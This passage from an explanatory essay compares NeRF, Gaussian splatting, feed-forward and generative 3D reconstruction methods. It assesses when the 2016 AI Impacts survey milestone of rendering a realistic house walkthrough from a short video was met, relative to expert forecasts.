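| mip-NeRF 360 | 27.69 | 0.237 | 48 hours | 0.06 | 8.6 MB |
| Gaussian splatting, 7,000 rounds | 25.60 | 0.279 | 6.4 minutes | 160 | 523 MB |
| Gaussian splatting, 30,000 rounds | 27.21 | 0.214 | 42 minutes | 134 | 734 MB |

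The 48-hour figure is for a single graphics processor, which was faster than the one used for the other methods. After 30,000 rounds of training, Gaussian splatting has a PSNR half a decibel lower than mip-NeRF 360's but a better LPIPS score, and it renders about 2,000 times as fast. On two smaller sets of real scenes, its PSNR was 0.9 dB higher in one and nearly equal in the other. It requires about 85 times as much storage as mip-NeRF 360. *RadSplat* (2024) later raised the speed above 900 frames per second by combining splatting with a radiance field.

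Gaussian splatting kept much of NeRF but dropped the neural network and the sampling along rays. It uses NeRF's blending formula with splats in place of samples, the colour still depends on the viewing direction, and gradient descent still fits each scene from scratch to photographs with known camera poses. Kerbl and colleagues concluded that fast, high-quality results don't strictly require a continuous representation, while Ramamoorthi saw the continuous volume as NeRF's lasting insight. These views are closer than they seem, because each Gaussian is a small, smooth volume and gradient descent depends on that smoothness.

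Like NeRF, the method also needs photographs that cover the scene well. It produces coarse, stretched blobs in regions that few photographs show, and visible errors in views that overlap little with the photographs. Surfaces can pop in and out as the camera moves, because two large Gaussians may suddenly swap places in the depth order.

### Reconstruction in a single pass

Many different shapes can match three photographs of a blank wall, but a person who has seen other rooms would guess that the wall is flat. Feed-forward reconstruction trains one network on many scenes so that it learns which shapes are likely. The network can then produce the 3D structure of a new scene from its photographs in one pass, without any fitting.

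An influential example is *VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which takes from one to several hundred images and doesn't need camera poses. A stronger successor, *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026), enlarged the network to as many as 10 billion weights and used more than 15 times as much labelled training data.

VGGT-Ω divides each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers describing it. It also adds a token for the camera and 16 tokens for the scene as a whole. The tokens then pass through layers of attention, an operation that updates each token with a weighted mixture of the others. Some layers mix tokens within a single image. Others mix them across all the images, which allows the network to relate a door frame in one photograph to the same frame in another. The computation needed to mix tokens across all the images grows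 with the square of the number of tokens, so VGGT-Ω mixes only the scene tokens in a quarter of the cross-image layers.

At the end, the network produces a camera pose and field of view for each image, and a depth for every pixel. These are enough to place each pixel in space:

$$\mathbf{X} = R\,\bigl(D(\mathbf{u})\,K^{-1}\mathbf{u}\bigr) + \mathbf{t}$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the pixel's position in the image, $D(\mathbf{u})$ is its depth, $K$ describes the lens, and $R$ and $\mathbf{t}$ are the camera's orientation and position.

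Wang and colleagues tested the poses by measuring the errors in relative rotation and direction of movement between pairs of images, and combining them into a score from 0 to 100. With ten random frames from each of a set of house-tour videos, and counting errors up to 30 degrees, the original VGGT scored 85.3 in 0.2 seconds, while a version of the COLMAP software with learned feature matching scored 45.2 in about 15 seconds. Ten random frames is a hard test for COLMAP, though, because it relies on plenty of overlap between images. On ETH3D, another set of real scenes, VGGT scored 18.8 and the largest VGGT-Ω scored 56.3 on a stricter measure that counts errors only up to 3 degrees.

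This speed depends on a large training run. Training VGGT took nine days on 64 data-centre processors, but it does not have to be repeated for each new scene. As Wang and colleagues increased the number of training sequences for VGGT-Ω from about two thousand to two million, the average error in the position of points kept falling, from 0.275 to 0.073. Many of the training labels came from older methods. To label ordinary videos, the team ran COLMAP, sometimes starting from VGGT's estimates, and kept only the most reliable results.

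VGGT-Ω can learn mistakes from its data, such as treating people as part of the ground, and it sometimes attaches bits of sky to objects in front. A depth map also gives only one surface per pixel, which is the more basic limitation for view synthesis. The points therefore cover the surfaces the cameras saw, with gaps behind them, and do not yet form a realistic image.

*InfiniSplat v2* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned such points into Gaussians. It took points predicted by Depth Anything 3, a geometry model similar to VGGT, kept them fixed, and trained a second network to give each one a size, shape, colour and opacity. Hu and colleagues trained this network on views at large angles to the input photographs. It also learned to make stray points nearly transparent, without labels identifying them as errors. With 4, 8 or 16 photographs from six collections of scenes, and with known poses,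 InfiniSplat v2's average LPIPS was 25.8% lower than that of the best competing feed-forward method. The second network was trained only on parts of a new view that at least one input photograph showed, so it was not trained to fill in the rest.

### Recovering and inventing

Photographs of the front of a sofa show what colour it should be in a rendering, but if nobody photographed the back, the best a program can do is choose a plausible colour. Feed-forward methods already do some guessing, for example when VGGT places two photographs with no overlap in a single scene, but they work poorly when several answers are possible. *PixGR* (2026) attributes their blur and failures in hidden regions to their inability to represent uncertainty. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average, so if the back of the sofa is equally likely to be red or blue, it predicts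 purple.

A generative model produces one of the possibilities. *Stable Virtual Camera* (2025) introduced a well-known model of this kind. Its inputs are one or more photographs, their camera poses, and the poses of the views to produce. It is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It starts from random noise and removes a little at a time until an image remains, using the input photographs to determine the content. *Geometrically Consistent Multi-View Scene Generation from Freehand Sketches* (2026) reports that version 1.1 has 1.3 billion weights and produces images of 576 by 576 pixels.

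The model receives each camera pose as six numbers per pixel, $(\mathbf{d},\, \mathbf{o}\times\mathbf{d})$, where $\mathbf{o}$ is the camera's position and $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction of the pixel's ray. These numbers specify the line that the ray follows through the scene. For a long video, the model first generates a few widely spaced anchor frames and then the frames between them. This helps keep the video consistent but doesn't guarantee it, because the frames are not rendered from a single 3D model. *Can These Views Be One Scene?* (2026) describes flicker and drift as a risk where separately generated chunks of video meet.

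*GaMO* (2025) measured how closely Stable Virtual Camera's images match reality. Given three photographs of each indoor scene in the Replica dataset, the model scored 0.677 for structural similarity, which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images. GaMO's own method, which extends the photographs outwards with a diffusion model and uses them for 3D reconstruction, scored 0.864. Such scores are partly unfair to a generative model, because a convincing blue sofa counts as an error if the real one is red. But *GaMO* also found that Stable Virtual Camera produced inconsistent shapes, which are faults whatever the real scene looks like.

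Stable Virtual Camera's main weakness is in rendering views far from the input photographs. *SemanticNVS* (2026) found that these views became blurry and unrealistic, although the model followed the requested camera path better than two other generative models did. *GeoNVS* (2026) added geometric information from the photographs to Stable Virtual Camera and got better results for both small and large changes of viewpoint. *FrameCrafter* (2026) started with a model that already generated ordinary video and trained it on only 1,000 scenes. It beat Stable Virtual Camera on three measures, including PSNR, on one large collection of real scenes, although Stable Virtual Camera was trained on about 80,000 scenes and 340,000 objects. Training on ordinary video apparently teaches a model much of what it needs to know about how scenes change as a camera moves.

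### The leading methods in late 2026

The best choice depends on how much of the scene the photographs cover. With many overlapping photographs, fitting each scene individually is still more precise. Wang and colleagues write in *VGGT-Ω* that traditional optimisation can reduce errors in camera angles to a few hundredths of a degree under good conditions, which is valuable for NeRF and Gaussian splatting. Feed-forward models can give this optimisation a good starting point. When the same group used it to refine the original VGGT's poses, the model's score on the house tours rose from 85.3 to 93.5, and the whole process still took under two seconds.

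When only a few photographs are available, feed-forward methods such as InfiniSplat v2 give the best results for the parts of a scene that the photographs show, while generative models that build on video models or explicit geometry give the best results for the rest. Tests of these generative models use different scenes and inputs, so the models can't be reliably ranked. Some researchers now combine the two approaches. *ReconSplat* (2026), for example, describes a feed-forward method that also completes parts of a scene outside the observed views.

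## Whether and when the survey milestone was met

The survey task is to turn a short video into a 3D model and use it to produce a realistic video from a substantially different angle. Its example, a walk through a house along a very different path, is quite demanding. The original NeRF paper includes no comparable result, and its real scenes were photographed roughly from the front. Whether NeRF or a later method met the milestone therefore depends on how strictly one reads each phrase of the task.

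### What the wording requires

The survey gives no length for a "short video". Warburg, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Nerfbusters*, chose 10 to 20 seconds because they thought people would find it tedious to film a scene for longer. A walk through a house takes longer, but even 20 seconds at 30 frames per second gives 600 images, which is plenty for NeRF. But the frames are all taken along one line, usually at head height, and most show almost the same thing as the frame before. Someone taking photographs for NeRF can instead stand wherever another picture would help.

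A radiance field is an unusual 3D model because it has no explicit surfaces, but the task only asks for a model good enough to produce the video, and a radiance field can produce an image from any camera position. Researchers can also get more conventional geometry from these methods. For example, *ExploreGS* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) extracts a mesh from a scene made of Gaussians. The new video also tests whether the shape is right, because a radiance field with the wrong shape can match every photograph but will look wrong from a new angle. I would be stricter about a generative model that outputs frames without building any model of the scene.

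 Such a model can still meet the condition if someone fits Gaussians to its frames, so in practice this phrase excludes very little.

Whether the renderings are "realistic" is harder to establish. PSNR and LPIPS compare single frames with real photographs, so they can miss flaws that show up mainly in video. *Zip-NeRF* (Barron, Mildenhall and colleagues, 2023) changed the fitting to suppress floaters close to the camera, which made its videos much better but barely changed its scores. The paper also describes objects that vanish when the camera reaches certain distances, which a small set of test photographs can easily miss.

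For the usual tests, Warburg and colleagues measured how far the camera had turned between each test image and the nearest image used for fitting. The average was 2 degrees for the phone-camera scenes commonly used to test NeRF, 10 degrees for the mip-NeRF 360 scenes and 18 degrees for the computer-generated objects. Few people would call 2 degrees a substantially different angle. In their own two-video test, the average was 29 degrees, and the camera had also moved much further relative to the size of the scene.

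The task requires a realistic video rather than an accurate one, which suggests that a system may make up things the first video never showed, such as the back of a sofa. But the video must be "of the same scene", and a wholly invented bedroom is not part of the same house. A sensible reading is that whatever the first video showed has to be right, while small gaps only have to be filled plausibly. Kim and colleagues similarly use generated images to fill gaps within a box around the scene, and leave out everything beyond it because the content there would be arbitrary.

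### Tests on a different camera path

*Nerfbusters* is the early test closest to the milestone's wording. Warburg and colleagues filmed 12 scenes twice with a handheld phone, taking a different route the second time. They fitted a model to the first video and compared its renderings with frames from the second. They scored only the parts of each frame that the first video had also shown, so that the model was not penalised for areas missing from its training data. They identified these parts by fitting another model to both videos, using it to place each pixel in 3D, and checking whether that point was visible from any camera position in the first video.

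The standard method in this test was Nerfacto, which combines Instant-NGP's grids with several ideas from mip-NeRF 360. Its typical failures were floaters and badly shaped surfaces. Warburg and colleagues tried to fix these with a small diffusion network. They trained it on small cubes cut from synthetic 3D objects so that it learned what pieces of surface normally look like. During fitting, the program removes density wherever the network predicts empty space. It also penalises density in places that no camera in the first video pointed at.

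Kim and colleagues ran a similar test two years later with Gaussian splatting. They objected that most of the second cameras in *Nerfbusters* stand behind the first ones, so a method has to invent much of the picture. For their own four indoor and four outdoor scenes, they chose test views that were far from the original camera path but still overlapped well with the views along it. Their method looks for virtual camera positions that would show many Gaussians from new directions and renders those views. It then cleans up the images with a video diffusion model and refits the Gaussians to both the cleaned and the real images.

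| Test | Standard method, first path only | Improved method, first path only | Standard method, both paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nerfbusters*, 12 scenes | 17.0 dB | 18.0 dB | 26.0 dB |
| *ExploreGS*, 8 scenes | 15.8 dB | 17.0 dB | 30.4 dB |

A PSNR of 17 dB means a typical error of about 36 levels out of 255, three times the error of the original NeRF on its real scenes. The models in the last column were trained on the test images, so their scores aren't a fair test, but they show that both representations can hold the scene well enough. They lack the information to place every surface correctly, because a surface that appears in a few frames from one side can match those frames and still be in the wrong place.

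The improvements are also smaller than they look. *Nerfbusters* deletes so much doubtful material that the share of pixels it can be scored on falls from 90% to 63%, and it sometimes deletes real things, such as a transparent vase. *ExploreGS* raises PSNR by 1.2 dB, but its LPIPS is almost the same as that of ordinary Gaussian splatting (0.413 against 0.414).

*Zip-NeRF*, published in the same month as *Nerfbusters*, reported much more favourable results. Instant-NGP looks up features at single points, although a pixel covers a cone that widens with distance. Zip-NeRF spreads six points across each section of the cone and averages their features, giving less weight to grids whose cells are too fine for that section. This prevents jagged edges and flicker as the camera moves closer or further away. On the nine mip-NeRF 360 scenes, Zip-NeRF reached 28.5 dB after less than an hour of fitting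 on eight graphics processors, whereas mip-NeRF 360 took about 22 hours to reach 27.6 dB.

The Decoder's *Zip-NeRF is another step towards a digital time machine* describes demonstrations of an entire house and garden that a viewer can walk through in a virtual reality headset. The result is very close to AI Impacts' example, but the input is not. The four large scenes in the Zip-NeRF dataset have 1,000 to 2,000 photographs each, taken with very wide-angle fisheye lenses, according to the *Zip-NeRF* page of NerfBaselines, a project that compares these methods. *SMERF* (2023) lists Zip-NeRF's scores on these scenes as 25.4 to 28.6 dB.

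A one-minute video has about as many frames, but it covers only one route. With photographs from all over the house, almost any new path passes near a spot where somebody took one. Zip-NeRF therefore shows that by April 2023 a 3D model could support a realistic walk through a house, given far better coverage than a short video provides.

More recent work has narrowed this gap but not clearly closed it. Feed-forward methods do well between their input views but much worse beyond them, which *The Less You Depend, The More You Learn* (2025) attributes to having to guess the rest of the scene. *WildCity* (2026) tested three methods on long street recordings by moving the camera 1, 3 and 5 metres off the recorded route. Images from all three got worse with distance, and a different path through a house would often be a similar distance from the first.

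Generative models handle large camera movements better. *Effective Multi-sensor Conditioning for Street-view Novel-view Synthesis* (2026) shows a model that keeps street scenes coherent when the camera rises above the car, moves into another lane, backs far away or turns. But the model also uses distance measurements from a laser scanner, which ordinary video lacks. The evidence that it can handle these movements consists of example images.

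*ENGRAM* (2026) uses a single image to generate the frames along a given camera path. Over 80 frames it scored 24.9 dB in a bathroom and 20.2 dB in a kitchen, while the older model ViewCrafter scored 10.9 and 8.2 dB. These results are impressive for a single image, but the camera followed the route of the original recording, so they don't show how well the method would handle a very different route.

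### Published verdicts

Two people have gone through the 2016 tasks and judged which ones AI had achieved. Levermore (2023) marked this one as true in March 2023, along with nine of the other 31. He explains the individual verdicts in a separate appendix, and his post doesn't mention NeRF or any other method for this task. His table calls the task "Generate video from a photograph", which leaves out the 3D model and the new angle. He describes his judgements as somewhat subjective and gives a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 achieved tasks, so he evidently considered several borderline.

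Alexander's 2023 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, *Through a Glass Darkly*, is inconsistent about whether the task was achieved. Its first table lists the task as achieved in 2021, five years ahead of the forecast, but two later tables list it as not yet achieved. He also leaves it out of the nine tasks he counts as achieved earlier than researchers in 2022 expected. He doesn't explain the change. His description of the task also drops the words "short", "realistic" and "substantially", and without them a date of 2021 is easy to defend.

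AI Impacts asked researchers the same question again in the summer of 2022, and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeats the house example in full. Alexander gives the median answer as 2027, about five years after the survey, although NeRF was already more than two years old when the survey took place. At first sight, this suggests that most respondents thought nobody had reached the milestone yet.

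However, the median forecast in the same survey for an AI winning the World Series of Poker was 2027, and Alexander's judges agreed that an AI system became good enough to do this in 2019. Respondents also forecast four to ten years for five tasks that, according to the judges, ChatGPT achieved about three months later. Alexander suspects that people often choose a number of years that sounds suitable for a hard but solvable problem. If so, the five-year forecast is weak evidence of what respondents knew about view synthesis.

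The forecast moved earlier in the next survey, in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a shift of about 1.9 years, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 3.65, among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities. These figures appear to be waiting times. If so, one year of the shift is just the time that passed between the surveys. The p-value of 0.037 is also not strong evidence, because this was one of 39 comparisons. Both later surveys kept all the 2016 tasks, whether or not AI had already achieved them, so the task's inclusion does not mean that AI Impacts considered it unsolved.

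### Comparing the dates with the forecasts

NeRF appeared in March 2020, more than a year before the 10% date of mid-2021, so it looks like an event that the 2016 respondents considered quite unlikely. But this depends on how one fills in the years between their answers. Both groups gave even odds at ten years. If the chance of success is the same every year, the probability of success within $t$ years is

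$$P(t) = 1 - 0.5^{\,t/10}, \qquad P(3.75) = 1 - 0.5^{\,0.375} \approx 0.23$$

March 2020 was 3.75 years after the survey, so this assumption gives a 23% chance of success by then, which makes NeRF's date only mildly surprising. The formula gives 75% after 20 years and 97% after 50, close to the 70% and 99% from the respondents who gave probabilities. It fits the other group's answers badly, since it gives 29% after five years and they gave 10%. A curve that passes through their 10% and 50% points, with the yearly chance rising over time, gives only about 5% by March 2020.

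The table compares possible dates under the constant yearly chance and under straight lines drawn between the 10%, 50% and 90% answers.

| Date | Reason for choosing it | Constant yearly chance | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2018 | Free movement with image-based rendering | 13% | under 10% |
| March 2020 | NeRF | 23% | under 10% |
| Mid-2021 | Alexander's first table | 29% | 10% |
| April 2023 | Zip-NeRF's walk through a house | 38% | 25% |
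| Mid-2026 | Strict reading, if later models satisfy it | 50% | 50% |

The 2018 date is reasonable only if the camera doesn't have to move far. If Hyper-lapse counts, the task was already feasible in 2014, before AI Impacts asked about it. March 2020 is reasonable if a moderate change of angle around part of a scene is enough and a set of photographs can replace the video. April 2023 is reasonable if the house is the most important part of the task and any number of photographs is allowed. All of these dates are earlier than the median forecast, but only those before mid-2021 are earlier than the 10% date.

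On the strict reading, with a single short video and a very different path, none of the results above is a clear success. But the survey's definition of "feasible" includes tasks that nobody has done yet, if they could be done within a year. By late 2026, a leading lab could combine accurate camera poses, Gaussian splatting and a strong video model to fill the gaps, and it would probably succeed within that time. This would put the strict date close to the median forecast of mid-2026.

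The same definition moves the other dates back. If NeRF met the milestone and took less than a year to develop, the task was feasible by about March 2019, when the constant-chance formula gives 17%. But if "feasible" ignores the time needed to find the right idea, almost any invention was feasible long before it appeared. NeRF, for example, could be called feasible in 2016, because volume rendering, neural networks and gradient descent all existed, even though nobody yet knew how to combine them in this way. Levermore avoids this problem by asking whether a lab had publicly achieved the task within a year of the forecast date.

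Even if one accepts March 2020, a single early success reveals little about how well the respondents forecast AI in general. In Levermore's table, 13 of the 32 tasks have the same median answers of a 10% chance after five years and a 50% chance after ten. If those numbers were exactly right and the tasks were independent, the probability that AI would achieve at least one of the 13 within five years would be

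$$1 - 0.9^{13} \approx 0.75$$

Even perfect forecasters should expect an early success on such a list, and anyone reviewing the list later will notice that task first. Drawing straight lines between the survey answers gives about three successes among the 13 tasks after six and a half years, and Levermore counted four.

Across all 32 tasks, he estimated that the respondents had expected about nine successes by early 2023, and he counted ten. Progress had been faster than they expected in text generation and coding, and slower in games and robotics. He also calculated their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21, or 0.19 in another version of the post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, which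 is only somewhat better than always saying 50%.
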